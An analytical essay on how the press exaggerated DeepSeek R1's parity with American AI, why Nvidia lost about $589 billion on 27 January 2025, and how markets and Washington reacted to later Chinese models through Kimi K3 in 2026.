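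Sputnik is a poor analogy. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, while DeepSeek built a model that roughly matched one OpenAI was already selling. The best later estimate put it about four months behind. A reader who took the comparison literally would have concluded that the United States was now the follower. Hetzner did raise that possibility, writing that China might be "on the cusp of eclipsing" America.

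As the phrase "Sputnik moment" spread, news reports also stopped naming its author. *US tech stocks in turmoil after Chinese firm unveils AI chatbot* (Milmo, Hawkins and Booth, 2025), in the Guardian's print edition of 28 January, attributed it to "one investor". Michigan Public's *DeepSeek* (2025), an NPR story from the same day, attributed it to "some investors" and phrased it as a question. MoneyWeek stated without attribution that the US was facing a new Sputnik moment. The analogy was already widespread by 2 February, when Malik (2025) objected in the Observer, in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, that it revealed less about DeepSeek than about "American neuroses".

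Good test scores alone would probably not have produced any of this. Moonshot released a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Mercer and colleagues give its reported scores as 77.5% on AIME and 96.2% on a set of mathematics problems, within about two points of R1's. Two days later ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a model that reportedly beat GPT-4o at a fiftieth of the price. But the newspapers of 27 January were full of DeepSeek, which had a chart-topping app, a startling cost figure and a model anyone could download.

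### What the headlines of 27 January said

Most of the headlines were about money. At 1:20 a.m. New York time, Fortune published a Bloomberg story, *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (Vishnoi and Hsu, 2025). By early afternoon it had also published an AFP story, *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), whose full headline included Nvidia's "$500 billion landslide". The Philadelphia television station 6abc carried an Associated Press story on its website, *Tech stocks tumble* (2025), whose full headline included a Chinese competitor that "threatens to upend the AI industry". In Britain, the headline of The Guardian's *‘Sputnik moment’* (2025) continued "$1tn wiped off US stocks after Chinese firm unveils AI chatbot".

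These headlines report a real fall in share prices and name DeepSeek as the cause, but none states that China had caught up. Readers had to work out what sort of chatbot could wipe out a trillion dollars, and the natural answer was one as good as America's. A selloff caused partly by the claim that China had caught up had become evidence for that claim.

The claim itself appeared lower down, in the opening paragraphs and captions. Hetzner wrote that R1 suggested China "has caught up to the United States". Milmo and colleagues described DeepSeek as "appearing to deliver the same performance with fewer resources", a hedged description that didn't mention that the claim was about reasoning tasks. MoneyWeek, summarising a Daily Mail article, wrote that the model "matches the performance of the best US chatbots", which extended a claim about matching o1 on ten tests to the leading US chatbots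 and to performance in general.

*Why is China's DeepSeek sending AI stocks spinning?* (2025), from the German public broadcaster DW, attributed the selloff to "claims of advances" by DeepSeek. But its photo caption, which is as far as many people read, stated as fact that DeepSeek's AI "offers comparable performance at a fraction of the cost".

Each rewording was small, and an editor could have defended it as a reasonable simplification for readers who had never heard of AIME. Several started from a phrase that DeepSeek had supplied. Together, the rewordings turned roughly equal scores on five or six math and programming tests into the news that China had caught up.

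Some early coverage had little evidence beyond DeepSeek's own tables. VentureBeat wrote that "when tested, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%" on AIME, wording that doesn't identify who did the testing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek’s r1*, shortened the claim to "as good as o1" but printed the abstract directly underneath, so his readers could see what he had left out. Few newspapers have room to print an abstract, but they can link to the paper.

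These examples show how the wording changed, and they can't show how common each version was.

### What outlets corrected

CNN corrected its main mistake the same day. After the markets closed, Goldman and Egan revised the line about the cost to say that DeepSeek had spent $5.6 million "on computing power for its base model", which is accurate or nearly so. They kept the headline and the comparison with the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies spend. KRDO, a local television station in Colorado, carried both versions on its website, and its copy of the later one has no correction notice.

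The later version also had a new section near the end, headed "Is this for real?", which included a warning that the panic depended on "the truthfulness of a single and relatively unknown company". The section also contained the false claim that no one was really disputing the cost. In that morning's story, Hetzner had quoted a post from 24 January in which the entrepreneur Neal Khosla accused DeepSeek, without giving evidence, of faking the cost. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, was meanwhile saying he believed DeepSeek had 50,000 H100 chips, far more than the about 2,000 H800s it said it had used for V3. That would not contradict the $5.6 million figure, since a company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,000 of them.

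Fuller explanations of the cost appeared mostly in specialist publications. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* argued that "the cited numbers are not yet true". Its author later added a note clarifying that he was mainly criticising how the public read the figure, because DeepSeek had explained what it covered. Such newsletters have far fewer readers than CNN, and those readers were the least likely to need the correction because they follow AI closely.

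People then repeated the mistake with a smaller number. In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, and this time Guo and colleagues included a cost table. It lists 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Most of that was for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and the rest was for training R1 and preparing its data. The figure excludes the cost of training V3, which brings the total to about $5.9 million, still without the earlier research.

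heise online reported that training R1 had "cost just $294,000" and described this as significantly lower than previous estimates. But the earlier $5.6 million was for a different stage of the work, so nothing had got cheaper. The line under the headline of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* was that a Chinese start-up had made "the market-shaking LLM for $300,000". After eight months of articles about what the first figure left out, two publications with scientifically literate readers presented the second one in much the same way.

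### In defence of the press

Reporters were right that R1 was important, because it was the first open-weight model to come close to o1 and DeepSeek had published the method. In training, the model writes 16 answers to each problem and a program checks which are correct. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and four of the 16 are correct, a correct answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely. R1-Zero learned this way without any worked solutions to imitate, and its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to over 70%.

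Outsiders soon had some evidence that the method worked. On 25 January, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported a similar experiment on a much smaller model, using only 8,000 mathematics problems. According to Mercer and colleagues, the model's score on AIME rose from 16.7% to 33.3%.

Independent evidence also suggested that people liked R1. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. By 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in a version of the ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers. The ranking measures what users prefer, and they may well prefer a confident wrong answer. Still, a journalist who checked DeepSeek's claim against the best-known outside ranking that weekend would have found support for it, which I think is the best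 single argument for the coverage.

Several outlets also published doubts about the panic while it was going on. Even in its morning version, CNN suggested that the selloff "may be a bit overdone". Nolan quoted Javier Correonero of Morningstar, an investment research firm, who expected larger effects in the short term than in the long term and pointed out that cheaper AI might increase demand for it. She also quoted Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, who called the fall a buying opportunity. A day later, O'Grady argued in the Independent, in *DeepSeek isn't the AI game-changer the Chinese think it is*, that whoever makes the first big impact need not win in the end.

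This defence works better for the scores than for the cost. Most of the same-day doubts were about whether investors had overreacted, and few reporters had the time or training to question a benchmark table. But DeepSeek had published the cost figure a month earlier and explained in the same report what the figure excluded.

### Kimi K3

When the press again reported that China had caught up, in July 2026, it had a stronger model and far more outside testing to draw on. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* reported that Moonshot's new model had "all but erased the United States' lead in the AI race". It supported this with a single ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), in which K3 had climbed above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking came from Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena.

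Front-end coding is a small part of what people want from a frontier model. K3 was third that month on Artificial Analysis's broader index, and Raschka's method puts it 95 days behind. Axios also mentioned K3 alongside a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, about AI capable of crippling governments and businesses. But hacking was K3's weak point, as the British and American testing bodies reported a few days after the launch.

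In January 2025 the exaggeration began with DeepSeek's own claim that its model was "on par with OpenAI-o1". Moonshot had said only that K3 was approaching Fable, so this time the news report claimed more than the company selling the model did.

The Axios article also wrongly stated that DeepSeek V4 "rocked the industry in 2025". DeepSeek first previewed V4 in April 2026, and markets reacted little. The article's list of foreign challengers included Fugu Ultra, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which reportedly reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos by drawing on American laboratories' models. Since Fugu Ultra depends on those models, it has hardly caught up with them.

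Axios did give some context that many of the DeepSeek stories lacked. It reported Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. It also quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who thought K3 was too good for distillation to explain.

Other coverage of K3 was more careful. The Straits Times used Moonshot's own word, "approaching", and The Decoder reported the poor hacking results. So a reader in July 2026 could find a good account of the gap within days of the launch. This had been much harder in January 2025, when no government body had yet published a test of a Chinese model.

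## Why Nvidia lost $589 billion in a day

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. No company had ever lost as much market value in a day. The previous record was Nvidia's own loss of $279 billion in September 2024. Before that, Meta had lost $232 billion in a day in 2022 and Apple $182 billion in 2020, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, a CNBC story. Records in dollars partly reflect how large the biggest companies have become, and Nvidia had just passed Apple as the most valuable. But the fall was also Nvidia's largest in percentage terms since March 2020, early in the pandemic.

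News reports put the loss at either $589 billion, as in Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history*, or $593 billion, the rounded figure from Carew, Cooper and Banerjee at Reuters. The difference is probably due to slightly different closing prices. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly filing, lists 24.49 billion shares, so a fall of $24.20 per share gives a loss of $592.7 billion. CNBC gave a closing price 16 cents higher, at $118.58, which makes the fall $24.04 and the loss $588.7 billion.

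The selloff was severe but narrow. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, yet most US stocks rose that day, according to the Milwaukee Independent. The Philadelphia index of chipmakers fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020, Dawn reported. The table groups some large companies by business. It draws on Dawn, NBC DFW, *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank.

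| Main business | Change in share price, 27 January |
|---|---|
| Chips for data centres | Marvell −19.1%, Broadcom −17.4%, Nvidia −17.0% |
| Electricity and power equipment | Vistra −28%, GE Vernova −21.5%, Constellation −20.8% |
| Cloud computing, AI services or both | Oracle −14%, Alphabet −4.2%, Microsoft −2.1%, Amazon +0.2%, Meta +1.9% |
| Phones and computers | Apple +3.3% |

### What investors had to believe

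DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia's chips, so it isn't obvious why its success should have hurt Nvidia. The usual explanation is that investors expected AI companies to need fewer chips. Demand for chips is roughly

demand = amount of AI work × compute per unit of work

DeepSeek's claims were about how much compute each task needs. If that falls and the number of tasks stays the same, demand for chips falls in proportion. But needing less compute also makes AI cheaper, and people use more of it when it's cheaper. Suppose customers run 100 tasks a day at 10 chip-hours each, and a new method cuts this to two chip-hours. Demand for chips would then fall unless customers ran at least 500 tasks a day.

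| | Tasks per day | Chip-hours per task | Total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| After, if use triples | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| After, if use grows eightfold | 800 | 2 | 1,600 |

A fivefold increase in use would cancel the fivefold saving and leave chip demand unchanged. If use only triples, demand falls by 40%, and if it grows eightfold, demand rises by 60%.

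Economists call the last case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Whether it occurs depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. If the price is proportional to the compute per task, c, and ε is constant, total demand for compute is proportional to c^(1 − ε). When ε is above 1, the exponent is negative, so a fall in c raises total demand. In the example, tripled use corresponds to an ε of about 0.7 and eightfold use to about 1.3.

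Nobody knew the value of ε for AI in January 2025, but some analysts were confident it was high. The investment bank Cantor wrote on the day of the selloff that progress would lead to "the AI industry wanting more compute, not less", and recommended buying Nvidia. A day later, UBS's *Tech stocks slide on DeepSeek concerns* argued that lower computing costs would increase total spending on compute. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, pointed out that the cost of computing had plunged for 60 years while Intel and Nvidia grew rapidly. He also noted that reasoning models such as R1 give better answers when they produce more text while "thinking", so customers could use up much of any saving on longer thinking.

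These arguments were about the total amount of compute, but Nvidia's profits also depend on the price of each chip. If weaker chips such as DeepSeek's H800s were good enough, customers might be less willing to pay a premium for the newest ones, even if they bought more computing power overall. Customers could also cut their orders within months, while new uses of AI might take years to appear.

Investors also didn't have to be sure of the bad case to sell. If they had previously ignored the risk and now saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia would lose half its future profits, a fall of about 17% would be justified (1/3 × 1/2). Most of them could have thought the Jevons argument was probably right and still sold.

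### As good, or as cheap

Two beliefs were circulating that Monday: that a Chinese model was as good as the best American ones, and that good models need far fewer chips. Only the belief about chips bears directly on Nvidia. If DeepSeek had matched o1 using as many chips as OpenAI did, this would have been bad news for OpenAI and its investors, but Nvidia would have had another large customer, as far as export controls allowed. Nvidia's shares might well have fallen just as far if OpenAI had announced DeepSeek's savings instead, even though nobody would then have written about China catching up.

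The pattern of losses suggests that most investors were thinking about chips. Vistra and Constellation sell electricity and don't compete with DeepSeek, but their shares fell because they had expected to supply power-hungry data centres. Shares of the other utilities in Hansen and Alpert's study, such as Duke Energy and Southern, rose. Meta's shares also rose, although it competes directly with DeepSeek in releasing open-weight models. The Friday before, Meta had announced that it would spend up to $65 billion in 2025, largely on AI, so it stood to save a great deal if AI became cheaper to build. Taboga likewise concludes that investors treated R1 as news about how much computing power AI requires. The results for Alphabet and Microsoft are harder to interpret because both companies buy chips and also sell AI services that a cheap rival could undercut.

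The claim that R1 was as good as o1 still mattered, because a low training cost is only interesting if the model is good. DeepSeek had published its $5.6 million figure in December, and Nvidia's shares did not collapse then. Many people came to believe that a cheap model could also be one of the best because of R1's scores.

The belief that leading AI developers would need fewer chips went well beyond the evidence. DeepSeek had shown that one developer could train a strong model cheaply, some months after others had shown that such a model was possible. It hadn't shown that the leaders could build their next models with fewer chips than planned, or that they would want to. A company that learns to train a given model for a tenth of the cost can instead spend the same money on a better one.

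### Tariffs, the week's delay and high valuations

Lee doubted that DeepSeek had caused the fall. He couldn't see why investors would take a week to react to R1, and he suggested that someone had tipped off traders about President Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan. Trump announced the plan later that Monday. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell 12%, and there was no second selloff after the announcement, which would make sense if traders already knew. Lee said he could not prove that anyone had been tipped off.

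The other share prices are hard to reconcile with his theory. Apple depends on TSMC for its processors, so the tariffs would clearly have hurt it, yet it rose 3.3%. AMD, another chip designer that relies on TSMC, fell 6%, about a third as much as Nvidia. A tariff on Taiwanese chips would not explain why Vistra lost over a quarter of its value. On Tuesday, the first trading day after the announcement, Nvidia rose 8.9%. If fear of tariffs had caused Monday's fall, this rise would mean that the announced plan was much milder than traders had feared.

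Tariffs hurt Nvidia a week after the selloff. StatMuse lists a closing price of $116.66 on 3 February, below the close on 27 January, and interactive investor's *Why Nvidia stock could be worth a third more* mentions worries about Taiwan-made chips at that time. The tariff theory therefore has some basis, but it fits the February fall better than the one on 27 January.

Lee's objection about the delay is stronger. In theory, share prices reflect public information almost immediately. R1 came out on 20 January, a market holiday, and over the next three trading days Nvidia's shares rose to $147.22. They fell 3% on Friday 24 January, then collapsed on Monday. The announcement that week of Stargate, a $100 billion data-centre venture by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, may have hidden some early selling.

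A better explanation is that most investors had not been paying attention. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of a social network, dates the peak of mainstream public attention to 27 January. Few fund managers read technical reports on language models, but they notice when an unknown app tops the App Store. Once enough of them had noticed, others had a reason to sell because they expected the price to fall. On this account, DeepSeek caused the selloff, but investors were reacting to its sudden fame as well as any new facts.

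High valuations help explain why the fall was so large. Nvidia's shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, which together is a ninefold increase. The investment firm Syz Group put the price at 33 times expected annual profits before the fall and 27 times afterwards. A standard formula for valuing a company that pays out all its profits is

price / next year's profit = 1 / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the growth rate they expect profits to keep up for ever. A ratio of 33 means that r − g is about 3.0%, and a ratio of 27 means about 3.7%. Investors who cut their forecast of long-run growth by only 0.7 percentage points a year would therefore have produced almost the whole fall. The formula is crude for a company growing as fast as Nvidia, but it shows how sensitive such a price is to small changes of mind about the distant future.

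The same goes for the power companies. An analyst in EnergyNow (2025) said the fall had shown that many energy infrastructure companies "got carried away". But high valuations can't explain why the fall came on that Monday. DeepSeek probably set it off, and high valuations made it much larger.

### What event studies found

Economists use event studies to try to separate the effect of news from ordinary market movements. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract the return this predicts from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If a share usually moves twice as much as the market and the market falls by 1.5%, the predicted fall is 3%. An actual fall of 17% then leaves an abnormal return of −14%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return.

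The most detailed study is *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper from Singapore Management University. Its window covers six trading days, from 21 to 28 January. Its model predicts each share's return from the market's return, the company's size and the share's price relative to the company's book value.

AI suppliers had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%. This group consists of seven large technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, together with US companies in the computer and electronic equipment industries. Suppliers that had discussed generative AI on earlier investor calls did worse. The average loss was much smaller than Nvidia's because hundreds of less exposed companies have the same weight as Nvidia, and because the period measured includes Tuesday's rebound.

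Zhao focused mainly on companies that might use AI. Those that had talked about generative AI most did 1.2% better than the rest. Zhao estimates that 733 such companies gained about $200 billion in total, about a third of what Nvidia lost. They continued to do better over the following month, which makes a brief burst of hype a less likely explanation. If investors thought AI had become cheaper, one would expect its buyers to gain and its suppliers to lose.

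Zhao also tested the tariff explanation by sorting companies according to how often they mentioned tariffs, and found no significant effect. But the test provides little evidence about Nvidia, because the sample left out chipmakers and other AI suppliers.

Other studies found losses too, though they are less informative. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) reports a significant negative reaction among US semiconductor stocks. *Deepseek’s Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers* (Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 of the largest technology companies from ten days before R1's release to ten days after. It reports negative abnormal returns throughout, including before the release, when R1 can hardly have caused them. *Volatility Clustering in Semiconductor Stock Returns* (Adelabu and Popoola, 2026) uses daily returns of Nvidia, AMD and Intel from 2015 to March 2025,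 and reports that volatility rose more after bad news about AI than after good news.

The selloff also went against the usual pattern. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases of leading models and found that the shares most sensitive to AI generally outperformed the least sensitive around those dates. It lists 27 January, a week after R1's release, as a separate event.

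All event studies of this episode have trouble separating DeepSeek's effect from whatever else happened in the same few days, and adding more companies does little to help because they all experienced those same days. Taboga, who reports plain price changes from 24 to 27 January, warns that companies were also publishing quarterly results and that his figures don't measure cause and effect. The studies establish that AI suppliers lost far more than normal market movements would predict. The evidence for attributing those losses to DeepSeek comes from which companies fell and what investors said at the time.

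### The recovery

Nvidia regained $260 billion on Tuesday 28 January, then the second-largest one-day gain in value by any company, according to the fund manager Invesco. Recovering the rest took three weeks or more than four months, depending on the measure. On 18 February the shares briefly traded above $143, higher than before the selloff, and a column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) declared the panic over. But they ended that day lower, and in April they dropped to just above $94. Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record* attributes the drop to US trade restrictions, Chinese competition and a wider fall in technology shares.

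Stocknear's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* lists a closing price of $142.63 on 9 June, one cent above the close on the last day before the selloff. The shares closed at a record $154.31 on 25 June. Because the April fall also had other causes, February is probably a better date than June for the end of the DeepSeek effect.

The large technology companies did not make the spending cuts that investors had feared most. Within two weeks of the selloff, Alphabet said it would make about $75 billion in capital investments in 2025, and Amazon indicated it would spend about $100 billion. Quartz reported that the European Commission had announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. On the day of the selloff, Morningstar strategist Brian Colello had expected a similar outcome because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. During such a shortage, a modest fall in demand mostly shortens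 the queue of buyers. Later in February, Jensen Huang said that investors had misunderstood what DeepSeek meant for Nvidia (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*).

Nvidia recovered, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Becomes First $5 Trillion Firm as AI Rally Picks Up Steam* (2025). Between the quarters ending in April 2025 and April 2026, its revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Taboga, who gives these figures, calls this growth the Jevons paradox in practice.

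The figures show that the feared collapse in chip demand didn't happen. They are weaker evidence for the paradox, which requires that the fall in cost caused the growth in demand. Models also became far more capable over those 18 months, so people would have used them more even at the old prices, and some of OpenRouter's growth came from developers joining the marketplace.

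## Why later Chinese releases moved markets and Washington less, until Kimi K3

For almost 18 months after DeepSeek released R1, no Chinese model set off a comparable selloff. Then Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. American chip shares ended their worst week in over a year, and the White House accused Moonshot of copying an American model. But most of that week's fall in chip shares came before K3, and officials had been drafting measures against Chinese models since 2025. The dates therefore only partly support the explanation that investors and officials had grown used to Chinese progress until K3 was good enough to alarm them.

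### Eight releases after R1

In the table, a dash marks missing information. The last column leaves out CAISI's evaluations, which covered at least five of these models, because testing a model does not commit the government to any action.

| Release | Developer's claim | Chip shares | US official action within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | — | — | Commerce Department privately circulates draft rules on Chinese open models (summer 2025) |
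| DeepSeek V3.1, August 2025 | — | — | The same draft rules |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | — | — | — |
| DeepSeek V4, 24 April 2026 | Rivals the top closed models | Little movement by 27 April | State Department cable on distillation, at about the same time |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Chip index at a record high in late June | — |
| Kimi K3, 17 July 2026 | Behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Chip index −1.6% on 17 July, about −10% for the week; Nvidia −2.2% on 17 July | Accusation of distillation, threat of sanctions, investigation |
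| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 9 September 2026 | Beats GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on some tests | — | — |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October 2026 | Level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | — | Limits on remote access to chips, 16 November |

Timing alone doesn't reliably show what officials were responding to. The White House issued a memo on distillation the day before V4 came out, and three security agencies issued an advisory the day before V4.1 Flash. The November limits followed K3.1 Pro by about three weeks, but they resulted from the scandal over Nvidia chips that had reached China. Later that month, the Commerce Department blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary and six companies linked to the Singapore firm Megaspeed after an investigation that began in 2024, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

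Some officials were also worried about Chinese models throughout 2025, despite the lack of public action. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. According to the same report, the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, and the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these plans.

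### Why V4 left markets calm

DeepSeek announced that V4 Pro had "performance rivaling the world's top closed-source models", much the same claim it had made for R1. V4 also had two features that might have worried Nvidia's shareholders more than R1 did. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. DeepSeek also said it had used Huawei's chips to train the model (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*). Yet on the next trading day, the South Korean and Taiwanese stock markets, which depend heavily on chipmakers, reached new highs.

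Analysts quoted in BusinessWorld thought investors had expected the launch. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said it had followed "a rather predictable path", since other developers had already explored similar ways to make models efficient. By then, several Chinese companies were releasing models about as good as DeepSeek's. Su added that share prices already reflected the prospect of new competitors.

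How far a release moves share prices can depend heavily on what investors already expected. Suppose chip shares are worth 100 if no cheap, strong rival to the American models appears, and 80 if one does. Investors who put the chance of a rival at 10% will pay 98, and will lose about 18% if it arrives. Investors who put the chance at 90% will pay only 82, and will lose about 2%. The rival does the same damage to chipmakers' business in both cases. The quiet market after V4 is therefore consistent with investors taking Chinese AI very seriously.

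DeepSeek was also fairly modest in its technical report, estimating that V4 trailed the frontier by "approximately three to six months". That estimate is closer to CAISI's eight months than the gap the announcement suggested, and it gave investors who read the report little reason to panic.

BusinessWorld also listed the high valuations of American technology companies among the causes of the 2025 panic and said those conditions had gone. This is harder to accept, since the Philadelphia chip index doubled in the first half of 2026, according to van Doorn (2026), in *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*. But profits had also grown. On 17 July a fund that holds the index's shares traded at 22.8 times expected annual profits. If profit forecasts hadn't changed during July, the ratio was about 28 at the end of June, before the fund fell 18%. Nvidia's ratio was 33 before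 its shares fell in January 2025. Chip shares may therefore have been somewhat cheaper relative to profits than in January 2025, although it is awkward to compare a fund with a single company.

V4 did move share prices in Hong Kong. Shares of SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, rose 10%, while those of DeepSeek's direct competitors MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 9%. The competitors' declines make sense because a good, cheap Chinese model takes customers from other Chinese developers first.

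### How much of July's fall was due to Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July in Beijing, when it was still Thursday 16 July in the United States. The chip index fell 1.6% that Friday, bringing its loss for the week to about 10%, according to *Chip stock pullback sparks worries about AI rally strength, leveraged trades* (Cherian, Ahmed and Krauskopf). The index must therefore have already been down about 8.5% by the end of Thursday, before the first full day of American trading after the launch.

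Some outlets still gave K3 as the cause. On Friday morning, when the index was down 3.9%, The Edge Singapore reported that Moonshot had triggered the selloff in chipmakers. The index had recovered more than half of that loss by the close, which Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026) attributed to large investors buying at the lower prices. ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026), published the same afternoon, didn't mention K3 and instead cited profit-taking, doubts about the cost of AI and the prospect of higher interest rates.

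Thursday's fall of 4.3% had other explanations too. TSMC reported a 77% rise in profit but raised its planned spending for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, which made investors wonder how long such spending could continue. News also came out that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and weaker at programming than expected, according to 金融界's *美股“AI信仰”遭遇严峻考验* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost 4.4% that day. A fragile ceasefire between the United States and Iran was also pushing up oil prices, and a strategist quoted in Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks* called the selloff a "rotation story", in which investors moved from technology into energy, property and consumer staples.

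Chip shares had already fallen further than this without K3, when the index lost 6.3% on 1 July and 5.4% on 2 July. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the fall to investors moving money from companies that build AI infrastructure to companies that sell software.

Borrowed money probably made all of these falls worse. Some funds promise investors three times the chip index's daily return. With $100 of investors' money, such a fund holds $300 of exposure to chip shares. If the index falls 5%, the fund loses $15, leaving $85 of investors' money and $285 of exposure. Its limit is now three times $85, or $255, so it has to sell $30 of exposure, whatever its managers think of Moonshot. Cherian and colleagues reported that one of these funds lost more than half its value between late June and 17 July.

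K3 also doesn't explain the pattern of losses very well. On Thursday the American shares of SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, fell 13.5%, and shares of the storage company SanDisk fell 12.6%. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and therefore needs an unusually large amount of memory, so memory makers should have been among the last to lose value.

K3 probably caused much of Friday's early drop, and some of the selling of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. But even if it caused all of Friday's losses, they were much smaller than those on 27 January 2025. The chip index fell about a sixth as far, and Nvidia about an eighth as far. The clearest loser was again a Chinese rival, Z.ai. Its shares fell almost 40% over two trading sessions in Hong Kong, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). One analyst estimated that K3 had cut the combined value of OpenAI and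 Anthropic by $314 billion, but neither company had publicly traded shares that could show such a fall.

Nvidia regained nearly half its January 2025 loss in a single day, but there was no similar rebound after K3. On 28 July the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, closed 9.5% below its June record, and the next day SK Hynix fell another 19% despite a sixfold rise in profit, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026). Most chip shares were still up for the year. If K3 had been the main cause of the fall, prices should have recovered at least partly by then as investors had second thoughts about it, but investors had several other reasons not to buy.

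### Had investors misread the model?

Lango (2026), in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, argued that investors had misread the release. Moonshot had just run short of chips to serve its customers, which to Lango suggested that cheaper models would increase demand for AI infrastructure. This is the same Jevons argument that was made in 2025. The shortage shows that many people wanted K3, but not that total demand rose, since some of them may have been leaving American services that had chips to spare.

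Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, called the selloff in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft "misplaced" because he didn't expect American companies or government agencies to adopt Chinese models to save money. He was probably too confident. The delivery company DoorDash was already using Anthropic's models for its hardest tasks and Moonshot's for simpler ones, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. That week, 179 American startups also wrote to the administration asking it not to cut them off from foreign open models.

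Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, was more pessimistic. He said investors in Tokyo and Taipei doubted that spending on AI would ever pay off, and that each free frontier-grade model added to their doubt. The worry in January 2025 had been that AI would need fewer chips, but Malek's was about revenue. If customers can download a model nearly as good as the best one, American developers can't charge enough to pay for their data centres, however many chips the work requires. This argument depends much more on whether a rival has really caught up than the one about chips did.

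### Washington's response

American officials moved faster than they had after any release since R1. Axios reported on 20 July that K3 was "just about as good as the domestic technology" and that the administration was again considering ways to restrict Chinese models. Two days later Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot on X of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training, and of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. He published no evidence for either accusation, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the Commerce Department opened an investigation into how Moonshot and other Chinese companies had used such chips, according to *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge*,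 an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that President Trump had threatened to block access to Chinese models altogether.

K3 was only one reason for the change. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and an important opponent of the earlier restrictions, had left, and officials worried about national security had gained influence. Even before K3, a senior official had left open the possibility of action on open models, according to Semafor. Officials had also become more afraid of AI-assisted hacking, although hacking was K3's weak point.

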